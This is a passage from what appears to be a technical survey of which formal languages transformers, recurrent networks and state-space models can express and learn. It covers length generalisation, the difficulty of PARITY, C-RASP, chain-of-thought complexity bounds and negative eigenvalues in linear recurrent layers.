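
The theorems so far concern which languages a network can recognise with some setting of its weights. Experiments show what it learns in training, and the standard experiment trains a network on short strings and tests it on longer ones. High accuracy on the longer strings, called length generalisation, is evidence that the network has learned a rule for the language rather than just fitted the training strings. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because suitable weights may not exist or training may have failed to find them.

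### Early comparisons

In 2020 Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on a collection of formal languages, 17 of them regular, to predict at every position which symbols could legally come next. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), who reused the 17 regular languages in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, report that the LSTMs had done well on all of them, while the transformers' results varied from language to language for no obvious reason. Transformers did generalise to longer strings on MAJORITY, Dyck-1 and $a^nb^nc^n$, none of which is regular, so a language's place in the Chomsky hierarchy was a poor guide to whether transformers would learn it.

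Delétang and colleagues made a larger comparison based on that hierarchy in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). Their networks read one string and produced another. In one task, Cycle Navigation, the network had to give its position on a circle of five cells after a series of moves. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs solved it perfectly on longer strings. They also did very well on Even Pairs, which amounts to checking whether the first and last bits are equal. Transformers struggled with Even Pairs and PARITY.

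Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that such experiments do not test recognition. The Chomsky hierarchy is about recognisers, but networks that turn one string into another provide evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. Predicting the legal next symbols also differs from recognition, because the set of legal symbols reveals information about strings outside the training data.

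### Training networks as recognisers

Butoi and colleagues trained networks to accept or reject each string. They compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer with future masking on 18 languages. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. For each language, the training set contained 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test set contained 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols.

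About half the strings were non-members, so guessing scores 50%. Random non-members can be easy to reject. A random bit string is almost never in $(01)^*$, and a network can usually reject it by finding two equal neighbours anywhere. Half of the non-members were therefore generated by making a few random edits to members, which makes them harder to detect.

The table gives percentages of correct decisions for eight of the languages. The means cover ten runs that used only strings of up to 40 symbols to decide when to stop training. The best scores come from 40 runs that used strings of up to 80 symbols for that decision, so they are closer to a test of what the architecture can do. In 30 of those 40 runs, the networks were also trained to predict the next symbol, the set of legal next symbols, or both, at every position of the member strings.

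| Language | Smallest known class | Transformer: mean, best | Simple recurrent network: mean, best | LSTM: mean, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | AC0 | 99, 100 | 60, 100 | 83, 100 |
| strings starting with 1 | AC0 | 98, 100 | 80, 100 | 94, 100 |
| $(01)^*$ | AC0 | 72, 86 | 97, 100 | 97, 100 |
| two kinds of brackets, depth at most 3 | AC0 | 70, 82 | 95, 100 | 91, 98 |
| a string, #, the same string reversed | AC0 | 64, 87 | 70, 95 | 74, 95 |
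| PARITY | ACC0 | 56, 60 | 71, 100 | 90, 100 |
| arithmetic modulo 5 | ACC0 | 69, 88 | 100, 100 | 98, 100 |
| MAJORITY | TC0 | 97, 100 | 90, 95 | 95, 100 |

The recurrent networks behaved much as automata analysis predicts. Both the LSTM and the simple recurrent network reached 100% on several regular languages, and the LSTM, which can count, did better on MAJORITY. The predictions were less accurate on Bucket Sort, where a string contains a list of digits from 1 to 5 followed by the same list sorted. Five counters would help greatly with this task, but the best LSTM scored 83% and the best simple recurrent network scored 96%.

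The transformer's scores do not match the circuit classes. All 18 languages are in TC0, so the TC0 bound predicts none of the failures. Membership in AC0 does not predict the higher scores either, because the transformer did better on MAJORITY, which is outside AC0, than on $(01)^*$, which is in it.

Training networks as recognisers also changed some earlier conclusions. On Even Pairs, the transformer had the highest mean and the simple recurrent network the lowest, the reverse of what Delétang and colleagues had found. On Cycle Navigation, all three architectures reached only 93%. They accepted strings in the correct format that ended in the wrong digit, and larger models and more training data did not fix this. Butoi and colleagues also measured how far each non-member was from the nearest member. On $(01)^*$ and the bracket language, the transformer performed worst on non-members only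 one or two edits away, although the training data included many of these. Tests with random non-members would have hidden much of this weakness.

### PARITY, sensitivity and sharp minima

PARITY is the clearest example of a language that a transformer can express but does not learn. It is in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network recognises it at every length. But the best of 40 trained transformers scored 60%, while both recurrent designs reached 100%.

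Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced transformers' difficulty with PARITY to its average sensitivity, which is $n$ because flipping any bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity is about $0.8\sqrt n$ for MAJORITY and 1 for FIRST, the language of bit strings that start with 1.

Their first result concerns layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are nearly equal, the division magnifies small differences enormously. Let $B(x)$ be the product, over all layers, of (one plus) the largest such magnification on the string $x$. Let $C$ be a constant that grows with the size of the weights, and $H$ the number of heads. Then

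$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}_n}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{as}_n$ is the average sensitivity and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all strings of length $n$. For PARITY, the first term on the right is about 33 at 10,000 bits and about 270 at a million. For MAJORITY it is about 0.26 at 10,000 bits and keeps shrinking. The reason is that attention averages over many positions, so one bit usually has a small effect on the average. If every bit is to change the answer, the network must amplify that effect, either with large weights or in layer normalisation.

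Strong magnification is fragile, because it needs a vector whose entries are almost equal, and a small random change to the weights will usually drive them apart. Hahn and Rofin express this through the sharpness of the solution. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$, equal to 1 or −1, and let $\Delta$ be a random change to the weights of total size $\rho$. The sharpness is the average squared change in the output,

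$$S_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

For a transformer with $L$ layers and vectors of $d > 12L$ entries, they proved that

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\; S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n}{n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

The last term is tiny for wide networks. For PARITY, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ is 1, so the lower bound on the sharpness is close to 1. A network that output 0 on every string would differ from the correct answers by exactly 1. For MAJORITY and FIRST, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ tends to zero, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

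Because the length $n$ goes to infinity for a fixed $\rho$ before $\rho$ shrinks, a typical error in the weights of a perfect solution for PARITY, however small, ruins the answers on long enough strings. Gradient descent always leaves some error. Chiang and Cholak had seen this behaviour in one weight of their own network, and the theorem extends it to every transformer of this kind that computes PARITY.

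Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. The sharpness of the PARITY solutions rose steadily with length. For MAJORITY, FIRST and the average of the bits, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. These measurements cover only runs that converged.

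Hahn and Rofin acknowledge gaps in their theory. It concerns very long strings and transformers without masking, and it describes the loss landscape but not the path that training takes through it.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, examined the full distribution of sensitivities instead of the average. They counted the strings on which no single bit flip changes the answer. PARITY has none, and neither does FIRST, because flipping the first bit always changes its answer, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. MAJORITY has nearly $2^n$ such strings, because most strings are not close to a tie.

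They proved that if the weights are random and layer normalisation has no added constant, then with probability 1 the transformer has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings at every sufficiently large length $n$. Almost no setting of the weights therefore recognises PARITY or FIRST, with a fixed margin of confidence, at all lengths. (With the constant that real implementations add, the result is even harsher: no non-constant function survives at a fixed margin.)

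Transformers learn FIRST easily in practice, despite this result. Those trained by Butoi and colleagues reached 100% on strings of up to 500 bits, and Kövér and colleagues also found that transformers learned it at moderate lengths. The theorem cannot apply to short strings anyway. With 12 layers and vectors of 512 entries, its formula at length 100 gives more strings than the 2^100 bit strings that exist. The theorem does not rule out success on MAJORITY, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture from their experiments that its solutions fill a region of positive volume.

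### Predicting length generalisation with C-RASP

Sensitivity explains why PARITY is hard for transformers, but some languages of low sensitivity are also hard for them. Huang and colleagues looked for a class of languages in which membership would directly predict length generalisation. They started from an idealised learner. For each $n$, it chooses from the transformers that are correct on all strings of up to $n/2$ symbols, picking one that nearly minimises a penalty on depth, heads, precision, the size of the weights, and attention to distant positions based on position alone.

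If a single algorithm with bounded penalty solves the task at every length, the penalty limits the learner to finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, and the learner rules it out once the training length, $n/2$, reaches the length of that string. From some $n$ onwards, only correct algorithms remain, so the chosen transformer is right on all strings of up to $n$ symbols.

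The qualifying algorithms include every program in an extended version of C-RASP, the counting language described earlier. The extension lets a program test a position modulo a fixed number and restrict a count to nearby positions.

To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on the 17 regular languages using strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested them on lengths from 51 to 100 and from 101 to 150, and counted a string as correct only if the prediction at every position was right. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. No circuit class and no standard measure of the complexity of regular languages sorted them as well. A few languages, including two that are not regular, show why:

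| Language | Smallest known class | Program exists? | Do transformers generalise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | TC0 | yes | yes |
| MAJORITY | TC0 | yes | yes |
| $(aa)^*$ | AC0 | yes, with position tests | yes, with position encodings |
| PARITY | ACC0 | no | no |
| $\Sigma^*be^*$ | AC0 | no | no |

The final language contains the strings of a's, b's and e's whose last non-e symbol is b. Its smallest DFA has two states. A single rightmost hard attention head also recognises it, by looking up the most recent symbol that is not an e. C-RASP cannot recognise it, because it counts all earlier matches and cannot pick out the latest. Trained transformers are thus more like counting models such as C-RASP than retrieval models such as rightmost hard attention.

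The account also covers tasks other than recognition, such as copying. If a qualifying algorithm reads a string of length $2n$, about $\log n$ bits of information about the first half are enough to compute everything in the second half. Copying an arbitrary string needs about $n$ bits, so no such algorithm can copy arbitrary strings of every length. If a string has no repeated symbols, the next symbol can be found by matching the last one copied. In the experiments, transformers generalised on copying such strings but failed when repetition was allowed.

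The clean 13-to-4 split warrants some caution, because Huang and colleagues tried increasingly complex settings until a network did well on lengths up to 100, which probably helped it on lengths up to 150 too. The prediction looks weaker at greater lengths. C-RASP recognises $(ab)^*$, but the best transformer of Butoi and colleagues scored only 86% on the same language with different symbols, on strings of length up to 500. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Butoi and colleagues used different position encodings and scored accept-or-reject decisions rather than predictions of the legal next symbols.

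It was unknown exactly which regular languages C-RASP contains until Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, gave a test that takes polynomial time in the size of the language's syntactic monoid. They built their decomposition from counters over all the integers. They could not use the Krohn-Rhodes theorem because C-RASP cannot express its basic memory cell, the reset.

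Yang and colleagues' leading example is a pair of languages with very similar DFAs, $(ab+bbaa)^*$ and $(ab+aabb)^*$, on which transformers generalise very differently. Let the height of a prefix be its number of a's minus its number of b's. In the first language, every b that takes the height from 0 to −1 must be matched by exactly one b that takes it from −1 to −2, so a program can compare the two counts at every position. In the second, the string aabbaabb is a member and aababbab is not, but both strings make each step between heights the same number of times, so these counts cannot distinguish them. Yang and colleagues report that membership in C-RASP predicted length generalisation better than any earlier classification across a broad set of regular languages.

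The hypothesis still has a counterexample in PARITY$_k$, the set of strings with an even number of a's and at most $k$ a's in total. C-RASP can recognise this language for every $k$ by listing the permitted counts, so transformers should generalise on it. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that in experiments they do not, even for $k = 50$.

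One problem is that the guarantee gives no training length, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be from the size of a C-RASP program. Zetzsche and colleagues therefore studied two restricted versions of C-RASP, one without subtraction of counts and the other without nested counts. For both, they proved that a sample exponential in the size of the smallest program is enough. The previous bound was doubly exponential. The proof compresses long strings by writing repeated blocks as powers, so that $a^{1000}b$ takes only a few symbols.

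The program for PARITY$_k$ has size polynomial in $k$, which gives a sample bound exponential in $k$. Checking only that there are more than $k$ a's takes a program of size polynomial in $\log k$, since $k$ can be written in binary, so the sample bound is much smaller. In experiments, transformers generalised much better on this language than on PARITY$_k$. The difference in sample bounds is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because an upper bound shows how many strings are enough without proving that PARITY$_k$ needs that many.

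### Looking inside trained transformers

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a transformer steps through a DFA's states or composes transitions in parallel. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internal vectors of language models, mostly from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, trained to track permutations of three or five objects. For each number of objects, they generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and trained models to give the arrangement after every step.

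They first worked out what different methods would look like from the inside:

- A model that applies one permutation per layer would know the arrangement after the first $l$ steps by layer $l$.
- A constant-depth method would make the arrangements at all positions available after some fixed layer.
- A parallel scan would reach about $2^l$ positions by layer $l$.

Probing and patching can distinguish these. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the current arrangement from the vectors in one layer. Patching tests whether the model uses that information. The experimenter changes the first permutation, runs the model again, and overwrites some of its vectors with those from the original run. If the original answer returns, the overwritten vectors carried information that the model uses to produce its answer.

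In every model, probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from a scan. Patching results also fit a scan, since the initial part of the input that a layer did not use grew exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model worked step by step. They also found no sign of a full constant-depth method, even for three objects, where two rounds of modular counting would be enough.

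The models divided into two groups. One group used only the scan. The other first computed the parity of the current arrangement, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach, and then used a scan for the rest. Early attention heads in this second group concentrated on the odd permutations, whose count gives the parity. For three objects, the vectors for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the even arrangements on one triangular face and the odd ones on the other. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Training a model on parity first led it to the second method.

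These models learned to track parity over 100 steps. This is consistent with the results on PARITY, because the sequences were no longer than the ones in training, and in Hahn and Rofin's theory parity is fragile on long strings but not ruled out on short ones. Accuracy dropped steeply beyond a length close to that of the training sequences. In the second group, the parity stayed correct for somewhat longer than the arrangement itself, and models that used only the scan generalised better overall.

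This evidence favours the circuit account of how the computation proceeds, with products of neighbouring blocks merging from layer to layer. The vectors, however, represent objects from the algebra of the automaton, namely composed transformations, which are the elements of the syntactic monoid. Li and colleagues caution that although each method implies a pattern of measurements, finding that pattern does not prove that the model uses the method. They also leave open whether language models use the same mechanism to follow a situation described in ordinary text.

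### State tracking in the models of 2026

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of problems that follow the algebraic classification. Each problem gives several variables their starting values, then a list of 8 to 64,000 updates, and asks for the final values. The same list comes in four versions:

| Version | Typical update | Monoid |
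|---|---|---|
| constant | give x its starting value again | R-trivial: partially ordered DFAs |
| overwriting | set x to 4 | aperiodic |
| self-reference | add 5 to x, modulo a fixed number | solvable |
| general | swap x and y | may be non-solvable |

The paper proves that, if TC0 differs from NC1, transformers with average hard attention and log precision solve exactly the word problems of solvable monoids. This puts their expressive limit between the last two rows. The construction uses one layer for each reset and eight for each counter modulo a prime, and the weights are the same for every input length.

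Trained transformers fell far short of that limit. The networks had 275 million parameters and were trained on lists of 8 to 256 updates, then tested on lists of up to 64,000. Transformers learned the constant and overwriting versions at the training lengths. Without position encodings, they began to fail as soon as the lists grew longer. With rotary encodings, which represent relative position by rotating queries and keys, they kept working up to about ten times the training length. The transformers did not fully learn the general version even at the training lengths. Networks with modern recurrent layers generalised perfectly on the first three versions and partly on the fourth.

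The failure on the constant version is also a problem for the C-RASP account. C-RASP contains every language with an R-trivial monoid, so these transformers should have generalised. Training may have been too short, or the variables too many, for the guarantee to apply, but the guarantee does not specify a threshold for either.

Models trained on ordinary text did worse than the specially trained ones. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one a transformer and one a hybrid with recurrent layers, did well on the constant version and got about 90% on overwriting, but were at chance on the general version at every length. Small models that were nearly perfect on constant problems in one format dropped almost to chance when the same problems were reworded as operations on spreadsheet cells.

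The tests also covered four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final values instead of choosing among five answers. All four did well on the constant and overwriting versions, but their accuracy fell to chance on the self-referential and general versions once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

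These results separate aperiodic monoids from all others, rather than solvable monoids from non-solvable ones. A possible explanation is the sensitivity of the word problem, which grows more slowly than the input length for aperiodic monoids but in proportion to it for all other finite monoids. For example, adding 5 to a variable changes all its later values until an overwrite erases the effect. More sensitive problems were also harder within the general version, but training on them in order of sensitivity made almost no difference.

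Sensitive problems also occur outside artificial benchmarks. The researchers took short Python programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. Many programs had very low sensitivity, but the distribution had a second peak at the high end.

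## Adding recurrence back: chain of thought and linear recurrent layers

The TC0 bound applies to transformers that answer immediately after a fixed number of layers. Two kinds of model do not meet this condition. A transformer with chain of thought writes intermediate tokens and reads them before it answers, so later passes depend on earlier ones. A model with linear recurrent layers updates a hidden vector at every symbol, as an LSTM does, but its updates are simple enough to compute in parallel.

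### A state written in tokens

Because each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes, a transformer with a chain of thought can run a DFA. It reads the whole string, writes the start state, and then writes one state per symbol. For each new state it needs the previous state, which is the token it has just written, and the next symbol, which it finds by attention. The feed-forward network then looks up the transition. For PARITY on 1011 the passes are:

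| Pass | Last token written | Symbol found by attention | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | even |
| 2 | even | 1 | odd |
| 3 | odd | 0 | odd |
| 4 | odd | 1 | even |
| 5 | even | 1 | odd |
| 6 | odd | none left | accept |

PARITY is hard for a transformer that answers immediately because every bit can change the answer. With chain of thought, each new state depends on only two tokens. Writing a token also removes small numerical errors, since the output must be one of finitely many tokens. In an LSTM's counter, by contrast, such errors build up from symbol to symbol.

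Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this method works for every regular language. To write the state after symbol $i$, the transformer must attend to position $i$ of the input. This is hard because uniform attention gives it only fractions such as $1/i$, whose denominators differ from position to position. To compare such numbers, Merrill and Sabharwal use what they call the layer-norm hash. It turns two numbers $x$ and $y$ into the vector $(x, y, -x, -y)$, which layer normalisation rescales to length 1. Multiplying $x$ and $y$ by the same positive factor does not change the result, so $(q/i, 1/i)$ and $(q, 1)$ give the same vector. The dot product of the vectors for $(q,1)$ and $(k,1)$ is 1 exactly when $q = k$, so attention scores are highest where the numbers match.

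The margin is small, however. For the neighbouring numbers 100 and 101, the dot product is about $1 - 5\times10^{-9}$. Average hard attention can pick out the maximum no matter how small the margin is, but softmax attention would need very large scores to do so. The construction also needs log precision and a slightly unusual layer normalisation, which rescales a learned projection of the vector instead of the whole vector. It doesn't need position encodings.

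### How much power each number of steps gives

Write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the languages that some transformer recognises with $t(n)$ intermediate steps on inputs of length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n),$$

where TIME and SPACE are the languages that a Turing machine recognises within that many steps, or that many cells of memory, up to a constant factor.

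For the first inclusion, the transformer simulates one step of the Turing machine per token. Each token records what the machine wrote and how its heads moved, much as in the construction of Pérez and colleagues. For the second, a Turing machine stores the tokens written so far and recomputes everything else as needed. This recomputation takes only $O(\log n)$ memory because a single pass is in TC0. A separate argument bounds the time. Each of the $n + t(n)$ passes compares a query with at most $n + t(n)$ keys, so the total is about $(n+t(n))^2$ up to logarithmic factors.

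| Steps | Enough for | Not enough for anything outside |
|---|---|---|
| about $\log n$ | no known problem that needs them | L |
| about $n$ | every regular language, and every language decidable in linear time | the context-sensitive languages, and roughly quadratic time |
| polynomial in $n$ | all of P | P |

Li and colleagues proved a tighter bound for chains of logarithmic length. If the transformer writes $c\log_2 n$ tokens from an alphabet of $k$, there are only $k^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 k}$ possible chains. A circuit can check in parallel whether each token in each chain is the one the transformer would write after the preceding tokens, then output the answer of the single chain that passes. This adds only a constant to the depth, so the language stays in TC0, or in AC0 at fixed precision. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's remark that they had found no concrete problem for which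 a logarithmic chain would help.

A linear number of steps is enough for the S5 word problem, which lies outside TC0 unless TC0 = NC1. It may not be enough for all context-free languages, because that would require a roughly quadratic-time parsing algorithm, and nobody knows one. The upper and lower bounds don't match, and Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the linear-time result as only a weak partial converse of the quadratic one.

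With polynomially many chain-of-thought steps, the upper and lower bounds match, so transformers recognise exactly the languages in P. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a class of transformers and a standard complexity class. They add that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues started from circuits instead of Turing machines. They proved that a transformer with numbers of fixed precision and vectors of $O(\log n)$ entries can evaluate any circuit with $T(n)$ gates by writing $O(T(n))$ tokens, for any polynomial $T$. Each token is the value of one gate. The position encoding specifies the type of the next gate and which two earlier values are its inputs. Attention fetches those values, and the feed-forward network applies the gate.

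The earlier four-bit PARITY circuit has 12 gates, so its chain has 12 tokens. On input 1011, the first exclusive or produces 1, 0, 1, 1 for its OR, AND, NOT and final AND gates. The second produces 1, 1, 0, 0. The third combines their results and produces 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last of these tokens is the answer.

The position encodings store the circuit, so each input length can have an unrelated circuit. Polynomially long chains of thought therefore give P/poly, the non-uniform version of P. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is uniform because one set of weights works at every length, but it assumes higher precision.

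Writing a gate's value as a token makes it available to the first layer of the next pass, so the circuit can be much deeper than the transformer. The content of the tokens therefore matters. Li and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on products of permutations in S5. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. To test whether a chain of thought helps only by supplying more training labels, they trained another set of transformers on the same labels. These had to predict the partial products at the input positions and could not read them back. They still failed, whereas transformers with a chain of thought succeeded even with few layers. The benefit therefore seems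 to come from being able to reuse intermediate results.

The transformer must also be able to read far enough back in its transcript. Salishev (2026), in *Transcript-Managed Transformers*, considers a fixed-precision model that can append to its transcript but reads only a fixed-size window at the transcript's end. Such a model is a finite-state machine, however long the transcript grows. It can still run a DFA if the symbols arrive one at a time, but it cannot use its old tokens as a Turing machine's tape.

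### Whether training finds the chain

None of these constructions involves training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can find a chain-of-thought solution to state tracking, including for non-solvable groups. The transformer in the proof has one layer of softmax attention, a feed-forward network and no position encodings.

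The input format, taken from a synthetic benchmark called LEGO, makes the task easier. Each clause defines one variable in terms of another, as in $b = +a$, $c = -b$, $a = -1$. The chain of thought is then $b = -1$, $c = +1$. Attention can find the next clause by matching a variable's name, so it never has to count positions, which was the delicate step in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

Training uses problems of constant length. How far the solution generalises depends on how the group acts on the states:

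- If exactly one group element takes any given state to any other, the transformer generalises to length $d^{c}$ for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, where $d$ is the greatest length the setting allows. Tracking the full arrangement of five cups is an example.
- If the states are the positions of a single cup, 24 of the 120 permutations take it from position 1 to position 2. The transformer then generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length.

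Huang and colleagues trace the difference to attention, which concentrates sharply on the relevant clause in the first case but stays partly spread over other clauses in the second. They also prove that self-training can close the gap. The transformer labels problems twice as long as those it has learned to solve and trains on its own answers, reaching length $d$ in about $\log d$ rounds. Experiments with the six-element cyclic group and S5 showed the same pattern.

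Expressivity results can't provide this kind of guarantee about learning a problem that is probably outside TC0. But the guarantee covers only one small architecture and one convenient format, and it sets a maximum length.

### Linear recurrent layers

A linear recurrent layer updates its hidden vector by

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t,$$

where the matrix $A_t$ and the vector $b_t$ may depend on the input at position $t$ but not on $h_{t-1}$. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba use layers of this kind, as do several forms of attention without softmax. Adding a coordinate that is always 1 turns the update into a single matrix multiplication:

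$$\begin{pmatrix} h_t \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_t & b_t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h_{t-1} \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden vector is thus a starting vector multiplied by one matrix for each symbol read, as in a weighted automaton. In higher layers, the input at a position also depends on earlier symbols, so a symbol no longer has one fixed matrix. A parallel scan can compute all the hidden vectors in about $\log_2 n$ rounds, as it can for weighted automata.

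A layer like this has a state and updates it at every symbol, so one might expect it to track state as well as an LSTM does. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba are nevertheless in TC0, like transformers. Expanding the recurrence from $h_0 = 0$ gives

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, b_j.$$

A circuit can compute all the terms in parallel and then add them, so the depth depends on how hard the matrix products are. In Mamba every $A_t$ is diagonal, so each diagonal entry of the product is a product of ordinary numbers. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply $n$ numbers. The main idea is to work modulo small primes, where every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. In S4 the matrix is the same at every position, so the product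 is a power of a single matrix, which TC0 circuits can also compute.

The proof assumes that the expanded sum and the step-by-step recurrence give the same result. Rounding can make them differ, but Merrill and colleagues assume the difference is negligible.

Products of general matrices can be much harder. Suppose a recurrent layer starts with the vector $(1,2,3,4,5)$ and multiplies it by a $5\times5$ permutation matrix at each symbol. The vector always holds the current arrangement of the five cups, so five numbers are enough for the S5 word problem. Diagonal matrices can't do this directly, because they commute with one another and permutations of five objects don't.

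Merrill and colleagues give two ways to extend S4 so that one layer recognises every regular language. The first applies a non-linear function at each update, which makes the layer an ordinary recurrent network and rules out the scan. The second makes $A_t$ a full matrix that depends on the input, and it keeps the scan.

They tested these predictions on A5, the even permutations of five objects, whose word problem is also NC1-complete. They compared it with two solvable groups that also have 60 elements, addition modulo 60 and a non-commutative group built from A4. They trained separate networks at each length and recorded the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy on whole sequences. An ordinary recurrent network and the extended S4 needed only one layer for all three groups at every length tested. S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, both for A5 and for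 the group built from A4. The result for A5 fits the theory, but the TC0 bound doesn't explain the result for the group built from A4, whose word problem is in TC0. Either these architectures can't express a constant-depth solution for that group, or training fails to find one.

S5 also appears in less artificial problems. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chess position from moves written as pairs of squares is NC1-complete. Twelve moves can exchange two black pieces while White moves a piece back and forth, and such exchanges can produce any permutation of five pieces. The hardness depends on the notation, because standard chess notation gives additional information, such as the type of piece.

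### Why PARITY needs a negative number

Mamba's membership in TC0 doesn't rule out recognising PARITY, but Mamba cannot recognise it at finite precision. The entries of its diagonal matrices lie between 0 and 1. On a string of 1s, the layer applies the same update at every step, so each entry of the hidden vector moves steadily towards a limit or infinity. At finite precision the vector eventually stops changing, while the parity changes with every symbol. Sarrof and colleagues proved this in 2024 for diagonal layers of this kind. They also showed that these layers can recognise every star-free language, so at finite precision the regular languages they recognise are exactly those with aperiodic syntactic monoids.

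*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) extended the proof to layers with non-diagonal matrices, showing that a finite-precision network can recognise PARITY only if at least one of its matrices has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies some nonzero vector. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries.

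One negative number is sufficient. Let the hidden state be a single number that starts at 0, with the updates

$$\text{on 0: } h_t = h_{t-1}, \qquad\qquad \text{on 1: } h_t = -h_{t-1} + 1.$$

On input 1011, the state takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, as in the PARITY machine. Grazzi and colleagues therefore changed the range of Mamba's diagonal entries from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ by replacing each entry $s$ with $2s-1$. This requires no extra computation.

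The negative number must also depend on the input. A layer that multiplies by −1 at every symbol tracks the parity of the string's length, not of the number of 1s. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that a single layer must have both properties, and that stacking two layers with one property each is not enough.

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

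| Network | Range of eigenvalues | PARITY | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | does not apply | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Once its architecture allowed a solution to PARITY, the model learned it easily, unlike the transformer, which can express PARITY but rarely learns it.

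### Reflections, rotations and permutations

Negative eigenvalues alone don't allow counting modulo 3. If all the eigenvalues are real, repeating a symbol eventually makes the state alternate between at most two values, and counting modulo 3 needs three. A rotation by 120 degrees works, because three such rotations return the state to where it started. But its eigenvalues are complex, and real diagonal or triangular matrices have only real eigenvalues, so they can't represent it.

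DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design whose matrices are not diagonal, comes closer. Its matrices have the form

$$A = I - \beta\, v v^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $v$ is a vector of length 1. This matrix leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged and multiplies the part along $v$ by $1-\beta$. In the original design $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so the layer can erase stored information but not reverse it. Grazzi and colleagues let $\beta$ go up to 2, where $A$ becomes a reflection. With $v = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta = 2$,

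$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two entries.

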